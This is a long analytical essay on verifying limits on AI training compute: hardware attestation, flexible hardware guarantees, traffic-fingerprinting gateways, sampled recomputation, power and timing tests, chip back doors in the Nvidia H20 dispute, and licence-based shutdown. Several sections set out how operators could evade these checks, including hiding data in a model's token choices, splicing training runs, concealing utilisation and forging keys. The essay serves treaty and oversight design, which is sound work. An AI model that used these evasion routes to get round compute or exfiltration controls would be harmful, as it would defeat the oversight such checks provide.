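A limited version already exists. Baker and colleagues cite open-source software from 2023 that ties a trained model to particular code and data, and Petrie and Aarne say that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on similar records. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the processor and the GPU sign a record of the software present at the start, and a temporary key signs whatever the machine loads afterwards. These tools can help a developer prove how a model was produced. The comprehensive version, in which every job gets a certificate, is still only a design.

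Attestation also depends on the security of chips whose makers put speed first. A flaw in the silicon usually lasts for the life of the chip. Nvidia shipped about 4 million data centre GPUs in 2023, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Flexible hardware guarantees

Petrie and Aarne would move the checks from the accelerator to a separate device. In their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, a guarantee processor observes the accelerator and checks its work against a rule, and a secure enclosure protects the processor and the accelerator from tampering. The guarantee processor can sign a certificate showing only that the work met the rule, so the developer's data never has to leave the machine. If the parties to a treaty later lower the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 operations, they can jointly approve an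 update to the rule.

In the strongest version, which the designers call an interlock, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor could, for example, replace the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the cluster. A hidden run on 100 chips would then have to send its data through 100 guarantee processors, whichever virtual machine it ran in. The design therefore addresses accuracy, permission and completeness together, but only for chips that have the device.

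The guarantee processor could also check the accelerator by repeating part of its work. A Blackwell chip contains 192 similar computing units, so a processor with about 1/192 of the chip's computing power could continuously check one of them. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result, to guard against a back door in one of them.

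If the treaty body only wants to verify past work, a simpler enclosure is enough, as long as tampering leaves visible traces and inspectors look for them. To guarantee future behaviour, the enclosure would have to disable the accelerator permanently when somebody opens it. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the top rating under the US standard for protecting cryptographic hardware. Engineers would have to adapt their protection for accelerators, which are a different shape and produce much more heat.

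Most of this has been proposed but not built. The one prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures an accelerator's power consumption at high resolution. Funders granted $4.1 million for research on flexHEGs in 2024, according to Baker and colleagues. Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a rough guide, that a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent is acceptable in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulations require the device and 20 per cent if leaders strongly support it.

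The designers hoped the device would be in large-scale use by 2027, which would require retrofitting existing accelerators. If manufacturers built it into new chips instead, the designers estimate that those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the others in frontier development. Changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and the older generation would remain useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The second figure is too optimistic for a limit of 10^24 operations, because an H100 that is no longer useful at the frontier still performs as many operations as before, and 100 of them can still reach the limit in 116 days.

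A simpler alternative is a meter on the chip that counts operations. Ansari describes one proposal that would spread small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Ansari found no working prototype of on-chip metering and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years before enough chips had the meter. The counters already in H100s would be cheaper to use, but they are accessible through the firmware and were not designed to resist tampering.

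A count of operations alone would not show compliance with this rule, because answering queries, which is lawful, also takes the site past 10^24 operations every 28 hours. The meter would also have to distinguish training from inference and identify which chips were working on the same model.

### Recording all traffic in and out

Other checks do not need a signature from the accelerator. A hidden training run is of little use if the finished model can never leave the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) therefore propose, in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a gateway that all traffic between the data centre and the outside world must pass through.

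1. The gateway receives the traffic at a point where the data centre has removed the outer encryption.
2. It overwrites the parts of each data packet that the operator could use to hide a message, such as unused fields in the header, and sends the packets out on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no message either.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector.
4. The operator stores the original data for as long as the agreement requires.
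5. The inspector later picks some of the hashes. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspector.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. An optical splitter on the fibre to the inspector gives the operator a copy of everything sent, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. To generate the random numbers for the overwritten fields, each party commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither can choose the result.

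The hashes commit the operator to a single record of events. If an operator secretly trained a model and served it to customers in place of the declared one, it would have to explain why the record contains answers that the declared model does not produce. The hashes therefore help show that the operator's declarations are accurate, and also that they are complete, to the extent that hidden work sends data out of the data centre.

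The biggest remaining leak is through the model's answers. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and even a careful check has to allow for small differences in the arithmetic, so an operator could hide data in the choice of tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the amount at about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could then leak 40 megabits per second and send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. At the same rate per chip, the site with 10,000 accelerators could leak 2 megabits per second, enough to send out a terabyte in 46 days or a 100-gigabyte model in under five. These figures assume that the site runs at full capacity and that the operator controls every answer.

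Faked hardware failures would leak very little by comparison. The operator could encode a message in the point at which an answer breaks off, but even the larger cluster would have only about 96 genuine failures a day to imitate, so the operator could leak roughly a kilobit a day.

The gateway does not prevent the hidden run. An operator would break the limit as soon as the chips had performed 10^24 training operations, even if the model never left the data centre. A company could also use such a model there, perhaps to solve a problem whose answer is a few lines long, and the gateway might not catch a message that short. Somebody would also have to watch the building for disks, hidden cables and radio links.

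Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the gateway but have not built it. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They point to existing devices that clean traffic at the higher speed. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labour.

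Taps inside the cluster could observe the hidden run directly, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. Baker and colleagues calculate that storing everything from one such tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the tap could record only samples. Tapping the fastest links, between individual chips, would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the server. Researchers also lack a way to prove from the recorded data that the cluster ran only the declared program.

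### Recomputing a random sample

Hashes and certificates are useful only if somebody checks the work behind them. The odds are the same as in a random search for missing chips. If 1 per cent of the records are false, recomputing about 300 records chosen at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of detecting a false share of 0.1 per cent. The number of checks needed does not depend on how many records the site produces, so the method stays practical at a large site.

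The recomputed result may differ slightly from the original even if the operator is honest, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. An inspector who accepts approximate matches leaves room for cheating, including the hidden 0.1 bits per token. The problem seems solvable for inference, since many systems already give bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, software and grouping of queries are the same. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that gives identical results for a frontier model however the queries are grouped, apparently with little loss of speed. The operator would have to log all these settings, and the inspector would need identical chips or a program that imitates them.

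Training gives an operator more opportunities to cheat. Baker and colleagues describe an operator who joins pieces of two different runs and presents them as one. Only the interval where the pieces join is false. If the run has 1,000 intervals, an inspector who recomputes ten at random will miss the false one 99 times in 100. It would work better to check every interval with a test that takes little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

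A cheating operator might also choose the training data so that the run appears to produce weights that came from somewhere else. The inspector can make this much harder by requiring a random starting point and a random order of the data, and by testing whether each snapshot has memorised the data it was most recently trained on. Experiments support these defences, but a random order is impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The operator could also submit code that looks like a training program but copies finished weights out of a data file, so that the recomputation reproduces the false result perfectly.

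Even flawless recomputation does not check the hidden one per cent, because it tests only the records that exist. But it helps show how much computing time the declared work actually needed. The inspector can subtract that from the total to find how much time the operator has not explained.

### Measuring power

An inspector can find the total by measuring electricity. Data centres already meter their consumption, and chips the operator has declared idle should draw very little. If 100 supposedly idle H100s were training a model, they would together draw about 0.1 megawatts, which an inspector should be able to detect with meters on individual servers.

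Training would be harder to detect with a meter for the whole site. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, a large language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. That load would be obvious in an empty building but is only 1.5 per cent of the consumption of a 10-megawatt site. Programs that classify work by its power and network use have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. The operators cooperated in those tests, and nobody has systematically tested the programs against operators who try to disguise training as other work. Ansari found no published study of how often power measurements would raise a false alarm.

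Hidden work is hardest to find on chips that are supposed to be busy. Baker and colleagues suggest calculating how long the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves, and it ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the work and the hardware. The inspector has to estimate the highest utilisation the operator could have reached. If the inspector assumes 40 per cent but the operator's engineers have achieved 41 without disclosing it, the declared work finishes 2.4 per cent sooner than the inspector expects. Over about seven weeks, the time saved is enough to perform 10^24 operations.

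If the inspector assumes a higher value to be safe, an honest operator with inefficient code will seem to have hours it cannot explain. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such operators improve their programs, perhaps for payment, since more efficient programs would lower the operators' costs. Comparing detailed power use with the pattern expected from the declared job could narrow the uncertainty, but a clever operator might be able to imitate that pattern in less time.

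Normal variation is also about as large as the quantity the inspector is looking for. When Meta trained Llama 3, chip speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. An inspector would have to account for such effects very precisely to explain all but 0.3 per cent of a year's computing.

Baker and colleagues designed their methods to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months, which is far more computing than this limit allows. Even 2,000 H100s working for two months would perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the limit. They expect external sensors to work best where a relatively small amount of undeclared computing is not a major concern. A few standard meters may be enough for a whole data centre, while precise readings from each chip might require changes to the server and one sensor per accelerator.

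### Timing and memory tests

An inspector can also test whether a chip has spare capacity by giving it work. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tried four such tests, none of which requires trusting the GPU, its firmware or the server. Three of them measure how long the chip takes to solve puzzles.

- **Search puzzle:** the GPU tries many inputs until one has a hash below a set value. This takes a lot of parallel work, but the time varies widely because luck plays a part.
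- **Sequential puzzle:** the GPU performs a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result. The times are much more regular.
- **Matrix puzzle:** the GPU multiplies large tables of numbers, which occupies the same circuits that do most of the work in AI models.

The researchers ran the first two on a T4, an older Nvidia GPU, and the third on an H100. In each case they compared the times with and without a language model running on the same chip. The puzzles took longer when a model was running, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

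In the fourth test, the inspector fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's fast memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, sends a nonce. The GPU has to compute a hash that depends on the nonce and on data from all over that block. If the operator has moved the block to the server's ordinary memory to make room for a model, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. In 550 measurements, it was easy to tell whether the block had been moved. Loading a model with 72 billion parameters forced part of the block out of the fast memory, and the delay revealed it.

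Over ten minutes, the three puzzles noticeably increased power use and slowed the language models running at the same time. The memory test hardly affected power use or speed, because it ran only at random intervals of up to two minutes, but it occupied 60 gigabytes of memory throughout. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes, so a site that kept that much memory occupied on every chip could not do much of its normal work.

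The memory test would therefore suit chips that the operator has declared idle. For busy chips, Gloria Z suggests using the declared model's weights as the test data. A chip serving that model already has the weights in fast memory and could answer quickly, while a chip that had swapped in another model could not. The operator might still run a small training job in the remaining memory.

None of the four tests identifies the work that causes a delay. A chip processing lawful queries slows down just as a chip with a hidden training run would, and the language models in the experiments were answering queries, not training. The tests also cannot tell two GPUs of the same model apart, so an operator could use a spare H100 to run the test in place of a busy one. If the inspector tested all 10,000 chips at the same time, the operator would need an extra, undeclared chip for every one it diverted.

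Monfared and colleagues left the choice of thresholds to later work and did not measure how often the tests would falsely flag an honest operator or miss a dishonest one. Even rare errors would add up at a large site. With random intervals of up to two minutes, each chip would be tested about once a minute, for a total of 14.4 million tests a day across the site. If one test in a million gave a false alarm, inspectors would have about 14 to investigate every day.

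## Who must be trusted before a treaty or licence relies on attestation

Attestation requires much more trust in the accelerator than power meters or timing tests do, because the chip signs the evidence about itself and the manufacturer vouches for the signature. A 2025 dispute between China and Nvidia shows why a government may withhold that trust when the manufacturer is from a rival country.

### China's questions about the H20

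The H20 is an accelerator that Nvidia sold in China, where US export rules kept out its more powerful chips. The Trump administration banned H20 sales in April 2025 and lifted the ban in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia. CTV News reports that the regulator was concerned that somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely, and demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks". (A back door is a hidden way around a system's security controls.) Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025) reports that the regulator also told Nvidia to submit proof.

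The regulator said in its notice that US AI experts had attributed "mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies" to such chips (Fortune, 2025). American researchers had argued that such features were possible, but that doesn't show that the H20 had them. The following week, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, confirmed that the US was discussing "software or physical changes" to chips to improve location tracking (Taipei Times, 2025). A Chinese official could therefore have accepted Nvidia's word about the H20 and still worried about its successors.

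Nvidia denied the allegation. Its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that its GPUs have none of these and should not have them. The post defends optional software that customers control, such as monitoring tools, and objects to controls built permanently into the chip. The location feature that Nvidia demonstrated later in 2025 was also optional software, but TRT World notes that the Chinese regulator had asked whether such features could act as back doors too. Nvidia will, however, make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

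*People's Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, called on Nvidia to produce "convincing security proofs", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. Attestation could not have provided them, because a release with a back door would still have matched Nvidia's reference values, and a circuit hidden in the silicon might not have affected any measurement.

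Chinese authorities soon discouraged companies from using the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that the guidance was strongest for government and national security work. Later in August, Nvidia asked its supplier Foxconn to stop work related to the chip, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO in Taipei to visit TSMC says in talks with US*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he hoped the company's answer to Beijing would be enough.

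A similar worry arose over the H200, a much more capable chip that the US government cleared for sale to approved Chinese customers in December 2025. According to Antena 3's *Peste un milion de comenzi în aer. China blochează cipurile AI H200*, the chips are made in Taiwan, but the US required each one to go to an American laboratory for testing first, which allowed it to charge a 25 per cent tariff. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* says this detour reportedly made the Chinese government concerned about hidden vulnerabilities. The laboratory stop gives someone an opportunity to tamper with the chips, even if nobody does.

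In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. CNA attributes Beijing's reluctance to concern about dependence on US technology, and China also wants to build up its own chip industry, so it is hard to tell how much fear of back doors contributed. Still, Beijing has publicly questioned the safety of Nvidia's chips, so accepting Nvidia's signature as proof of what happens in American data centres would be awkward.

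### One company in several roles

Nvidia designs the GPU, certifies its keys, publishes the reference values, and runs both the verifier and the revocation service. Suppose a government ordered the company to help deceive an inspector. Each role would give it a different way to do so:

- It could certify a key that belongs to no chip, for use in forged reports.
- It could release firmware with a hidden function and publish reference values that match it.
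- Its verifier could return "true" for a report that had failed, or "false" for a good one.
- It could revoke the certificates of another country's chips, so that all of them failed at once.

If separate organisations held these roles, one might notice a false statement by another. An inspector who kept the raw reports and ran a separate verifier could catch a false verdict, but would have no obvious way to recognise a false certificate. Gloria Z considers trust in how manufacturers produce and guard these keys as important as any other part of the scheme.

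Nvidia has its headquarters in the United States, so it has to obey US law, and a foreign government cannot see every order it receives. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully". He was talking about AI and export policy and did not say that Nvidia would forge an attestation report if asked. But even if Nvidia has done nothing wrong, a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that it would side with the US government in a conflict between the two countries' governments.

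An American inspector at a Chinese data centre would instead worry that the operator had tampered with the chips, which have been in its own building for months or years. TEE.fail showed that tampering can be cheap, at least for the Intel processors that often control the GPUs. Both governments might therefore distrust the same Nvidia chip, with China suspecting secret US control and the US suspecting that the Chinese operator has taken control of it.

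Changing the manufacturer would not solve the problem. If the Chinese site used Huawei's accelerators, the maker and the owner would both answer to the Chinese government, and the American inspector would have to worry about both. A Chinese inspector would face much the same problem with Google's TPUs in a Google data centre.

### What has to be true for a valid token to be right

The table lists the assumptions behind a valid token. Some matter more to the inspector and others to the operator, who also needs to know that the system won't leak secrets or report a violation that never happened.

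| Assumption | Who must believe it | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The factory built the chip as designed, with no hidden circuits | Inspector and operator | An open design, supervised manufacturing, examination of sample chips |
| Nobody outside the chip has a copy of its secret key | Inspector | Witnessed key generation, or a key that comes from the chip's own physical variations |
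| The manufacturer certifies only keys in real chips | Inspector | A public log of certificates, or a second signature from another party |
| The approved firmware is sound and has no hidden functions | Inspector and operator | Source code that both can read and rebuild to the same hash |
| The measurements cover everything that can change the relevant behaviour | Inspector | An independent audit of the measured system |
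| The verifier is honest and knows about current flaws | Inspector and operator | A separate verifier for each side, with stored copies of the raw reports |
| Nobody has tampered with the chip since it left the factory | Inspector | Seals, enclosures, cameras and visits |

The need to trust the verifier is the easiest to remove. Nvidia already lets customers run a verifier locally, so two governments could each check the same raw report and compare their verdicts. This would probably cost little beyond the software and staff. Both governments would still rely on Nvidia's certificates and reference values, though, so a false certificate would lead both verifiers to the same wrong verdict.

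Key provenance, meaning where a chip's secret key came from and who has had access to it, is much harder to check. An inspector can't tell from examining a chip whether the manufacturer kept a copy of its key. Gloria Z thinks key provenance will always require trust unless the key comes from tiny physical variations in the chip. Even then, somebody has to certify that the matching public key belongs to a real accelerator. The manufacturer could no longer copy a key at the factory, but it might still be able to certify a fake one.

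### How far a valid token should change an inspector's mind

An inspector can estimate how much these assumptions matter with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a violation after an operator passes a check:

P(violation | pass) = p × v / (p × v + (1 − p) × c)

Let p be the probability, before the check, that an operator is in violation, v the share of violators who pass the check, and c the share of compliant operators who pass it. The numbers below are invented.

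Suppose an office supervises 1,000 operators and believes that 100 of them, or 10 per cent, are violating a limit on training. Valid tokens are returned by 882 of the 900 compliant operators (98 per cent), while the others fail because of outdated drivers, repaired chips or similar problems. Of the 100 violators, 95 also return valid tokens. The office therefore has 977 operators with valid tokens, 95 of them violators, so a valid token lowers the probability of a violation from 10 per cent to 9.7 per cent.

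It falls so little because the violators also own genuine chips with approved firmware. A check is informative only if compliant and violating operators get different results.

Now suppose the office adds a workload check, perhaps based on workload certificates, that violators pass 5 per cent of the time and compliant operators still pass 98 per cent of the time. Five of the 887 operators who pass are violators, so the probability that such an operator is in violation falls to 0.6 per cent. Passing would be strong evidence of compliance if the chips' signatures were reliable.

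But suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance that a violator can forge reports at will, because it has extracted the keys or has help from the manufacturer. A violator who can forge always passes, and the others still pass 5 per cent of the time:

v = 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24

About 24 violators now pass, and the probability of a violation after a pass is 2.6 per cent, more than four times the probability without forgery.

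| Check | Violators who pass | Chance of a violation after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attestation | 95% | 9.7% |
| Workload check, no forgery | 5% | 0.6% |
| Workload check, 20% chance of forgery | 24% | 2.6% |
| Perfect workload check, 20% chance of forgery | 20% | 2.2% |
| Workload check, 10% chance of forgery | 14.5% | 1.6% |

The last two rows suggest that money is better spent on preventing forgery than on improving the workload check. Halving the chance of forgery would lower the result from 2.6 to 1.6 per cent. A perfect workload check would lower it only to 2.2 per cent, because a forger would still pass. Repeating the same check every day would not help against a forger either.

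### A domestic licence, an export audit and a treaty

The chance that an attestation token is forged depends on which authority is checking whose chips, so the same token can be good evidence for one authority and poor evidence for another.

A US licensing office that supervises a US operator with Nvidia chips has the easiest case. The same courts have jurisdiction over the manufacturer, the operator and the office. The office can demand records from Nvidia, inspect the building and prosecute anyone who lies. Nvidia would also risk a lot by falsifying a report for one customer. The office might put the chance of forgery at 1 per cent, and a passed workload check would then lower the probability of a violation from 10 to 0.7 per cent. The office would mainly need to guard against the chips' owner, and it would need a separate arrangement for companies that run accelerators they designed themselves.

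In an export audit, the authority and the manufacturer are still in the same country, but the operator is abroad. A US auditor can reasonably trust Nvidia's certificates. Tampering with a server in Johor is harder to detect, and the auditor may need Malaysia's permission to inspect it. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in a clean result, because it wants to keep selling chips to the operator. Huang told the committee that Nvidia had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that no company could stop smuggling on its own. An auditor would be wise to treat Nvidia's judgement of its customers as weaker evidence than its certificates.

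The foreign operator also needs some assurance, because it has to install an American company's software on its servers and may fear that the software will reveal commercial secrets. It can examine the published source code or refuse to buy the chips, but it has no say in the US rules.

A treaty between rivals is the hardest case because each government checks the other. Suppose a Chinese inspector thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the US government could get reports forged for an American data centre. After the site passed the workload check, the inspector would still put the probability of a violation at 5.6 per cent. An American official who trusted Nvidia would consider the same result nearly conclusive, and both would have calculated correctly from their own assumptions. The treaty therefore needs evidence that lowers the more suspicious side's estimate of the probability of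 a violation.

Verification also has to protect secrets. Harack and colleagues assume that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI, and that a treaty may have to cover even these uses. Revealing enough to prove compliance could then make a state less secure. They conclude that rules about data centre computations are not verifiable today but could be after about five years of serious effort. This conclusion is about technical feasibility, and governments would have to start the work before knowing whether they would ever sign a treaty.

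### Open designs for the root of trust

Governments could rely less on the manufacturer's word by publishing the design of the chip's root of trust, its most sensitive part. Caliptra and OpenTitan are open designs for this component. With an open design, Chinese and American engineers could both read how the component starts, which code it measures and when it uses its keys.

Gloria Z notes that some open silicon designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks. This makes open designs the most mature remedy for distrust of the manufacturer. She also says that security components shared by parties who distrust each other, such as cryptographic algorithms and operating system kernels, tend to become public goods over time. An open root of trust for accelerators might develop similarly, because competing cloud companies and chipmakers have their own reasons to want one.

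An open design covers only a small part of the trusted computing base. The rest of a GPU, including most of its firmware, could remain secret. Publishing the design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Reproducible builds let people check software by compiling the source and comparing hashes, but they can't check a chip this way. Even if the factory builds the root of trust exactly as designed, the manufacturer could have kept a copy of its key.

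### Keys certified by several parties

Another remedy is to require more than one organisation to vouch for each chip. A treaty body could witness the installation of each accelerator and add its own certificate to the manufacturer's. Inspectors would accept a report only if both certificates were valid, so Nvidia could no longer fake a chip's existence on its own. This would not help if Nvidia had kept a copy of a real chip's key, because the treaty body would unknowingly have certified the copy as well.

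A safer design would give each server two security chips with separate keys, one made in each rival country, and require both signatures. If each key has a 20 per cent chance of being compromised, and the two risks are independent, the chance that a violator can forge both signatures is 4 per cent. In the earlier example, a pass would then lower the probability of a violation to 1.0 per cent instead of 2.6 per cent. The risks may not be independent, though, because an owner with physical access could attack both chips in the same room with similar equipment.

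Requiring both signatures also lets either manufacturer block the system, because a fault or refusal on one side would make every report fail. Petrie and Aarne's idea of three processors and a majority vote avoids this, but any two manufacturers could then produce a false result together. The signatures use ordinary cryptography, but it is difficult to fit the extra hardware and persuade governments to agree on who makes it. Gloria Z mentions using more keys only as a possible defence.

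### Joint inspection of chips and code

Two governments could also choose chips together at random from a delivery, and each open several in its own laboratory to compare them with the design. The examination would destroy those chips, so the chips left in use would all be unopened.

How many chips examiners need depends on what they suspect. If a manufacturer put a back door in the design, every chip would contain it, so an examiner who knew what to look for would need only one. If somebody altered only a few chips on the way to the customer, a small sample would probably miss them. It is also hard to recognise a small malicious circuit among the billions of transistors in an accelerator.

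Joint inspection is therefore more promising for simple devices than for GPUs. One scheme that Harack and colleagues describe would need narrow-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides have verified and that can run computations without revealing private data. Inspectors could examine a limited number of relatively simple devices very closely instead of trying to establish trust in millions of GPUs. The jointly verified data centre could also supply the trusted computers that Shavit's scheme needs to repeat parts of a training run.

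The parties would also have to inspect the code on these devices, and could use reproducible builds to do so. Neither the special hardware nor the shared data centre exists yet, and the estimate of a few years assumes that governments make a serious effort to build them.

### Verifiable manufacturing

Inspecting a chip after manufacture is difficult partly because so many organisations have already handled it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check a chip's integrity from design to fabrication. It finds that no single technique gives enough protection and proposes several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm.

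Under a treaty, the strictest checks might apply to roots of trust and the devices that record a data centre's traffic, with lighter checks for ordinary memory chips. Ilhan and colleagues also suggest neutral verification authorities and ways to share data while protecting manufacturers' secrets. A neutral laboratory might have helped with the H200, because the Chinese government objected to chips passing through a rival's territory.

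A neutral authority would still be one more organisation to trust. Gloria Z points out that giving auditors access to a factory moves trust from the manufacturer to the auditors. This can be an improvement if both governments helped to choose the auditors and can send observers. Verifiable manufacturing as a complete system is still at the research stage. It also cannot establish how chips already in use were made, so a treaty would need other checks for those chips.

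### Tamper-evident enclosures

Open designs and supervised factories do little against an owner who opens the server later. Inspectors can detect this with a tamper-evident enclosure, a sealed case that shows visible damage if somebody opens it. They compare its condition with a record from their last visit. The operator would want to examine the empty enclosure first, in case the inspectors had hidden a microphone or radio transmitter in it.

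The parties could seal a single chip, a server or a whole room. Larger enclosures need fewer seals but contain more equipment that may break. If the site with 10,000 accelerators sealed each of its 1,250 servers, and each server needed one repair a year, somebody would have to open three or four enclosures every day. An inspector would need to attend each repair or reseal the server afterwards. An operator could also report extra faults to create opportunities for tampering.

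A seal also records tampering without preventing it. If inspectors return once a month, an operator who breaks a seal the day after they leave has weeks to train a model before the inspectors find out. The seal may be enough to deter a government that fears discovery, but not one willing to leave the treaty once it has the model.

Manufacturers already sell enclosures for small cryptographic devices but would have to adapt them for accelerators. Of these remedies, enclosures deal most directly with tampering by the owner, but they do not protect against a back door that was already in the chip when the enclosure was closed.

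### Licences that a chip needs in order to run

Every scheme so far leaves people to decide what to do about a failed check, but chips could instead be designed not to work without a valid licence. In 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster planned a bill to track chips and stop them from starting up without the proper export-control licence. The Chip Security Act would only require a way to locate chips. Infobae reports that Foster now plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting.

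Foster has not published the details, but a scheme of this kind could work as follows.

1. The chip proves its identity to a licensing authority by attestation.
2. The authority signs a licence that names the chip and sets an expiry date or a number of operations.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key in its hardware or firmware.
4. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives another.

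The great advantage is that the authority doesn't have to find a smuggled chip, because the owner would have to ask for a new licence or lose the use of it. But the scheme would cover only chips with the licensing function. Owners of older chips could refuse any update that added it, and someone who found a flaw in the function might be able to run a chip without a licence.

A licence would also have to be very short to enforce a limit of 10^24 operations by itself. If the authority allowed each of the 10,000 accelerators 10^20 operations, the site could reach the limit in 28 hours with one set of licences, so the chips would need new licences at least once a day. As with a meter on the chip, the authority would need a way to tell training from answering queries.

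#### When a lawful chip fails

Attestation can fail for innocent reasons, and an automatic licence would turn each failure into a shutdown. In the example of 1,000 operators, 23 fail ordinary attestation, and 18 of them are compliant. An official could phone these 18 and ask them to update a driver. An automatic licence would shut down the 18 compliant operators along with five violators, and leave the other 95 violators running.

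If the authority gave the whole site a week's grace after a failure, the site could perform 6 × 10^24 operations, six times the limit. A better rule might let at most 1 per cent of a site's chips run without a new licence at any time. Those 100 chips could perform only about 6 × 10^22 operations in a week, and the allowance would cover most ordinary faults, which affect a few chips at once.

That rule would not help when one problem affects every chip. The licensing service might go offline, or the manufacturer might revoke a firmware release because of a flaw. The authority would have to choose between shutting down lawful data centres and issuing licences to chips whose reports it could no longer trust. It should decide in advance who can grant an emergency extension, how long it lasts and how operators can appeal, because a hospital that uses a model in one of these data centres could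 need an answer within minutes.

#### Who can switch the chips off

Nvidia argues that a kill switch would be a single point of failure and would help hackers. It compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. An expiring licence differs somewhat, because the chip stops without a command and needs no hidden access for outsiders. But an authority can still stop the chip by refusing to renew the licence, which takes effect when the current one expires.

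The consequences of an attack also depend on the design. Someone who stole the authority's signing key could issue licences for smuggled chips, but could not use it to stop a chip that already had a valid licence unless the system also accepted signed cancellation orders. An attacker who prevented the authority from issuing licences could eventually stop every chip. Longer licences would give operators more time to wait for a repair, but would also let violators train for longer.

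If the US Commerce Department held the key, it could stop a data centre in Malaysia by declining to renew its licences. This would give Washington the power of remote shutdown that the Chinese regulator asked Nvidia about in 2025, though it would not be a secret back door, because the owner would know about it when buying the chips. A law that openly created this power could also make foreign buyers trust Nvidia's assurances about kill switches less, even for chips the law did not cover.

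Under a treaty, neither government could safely hold the key alone, because a government that could license its own chips could keep renewing their licences during a violation. Requiring both governments to sign every licence would let either one shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign, perhaps during a crisis unrelated to AI. The parties could require a majority vote from a panel of several countries, but they would still have to agree on its members and on who guards the machine that signs the licences. Harack and colleagues treat the location of licensing systems as one of a treaty's political choices, since the country hosting that machine could seize it or cut its connection.
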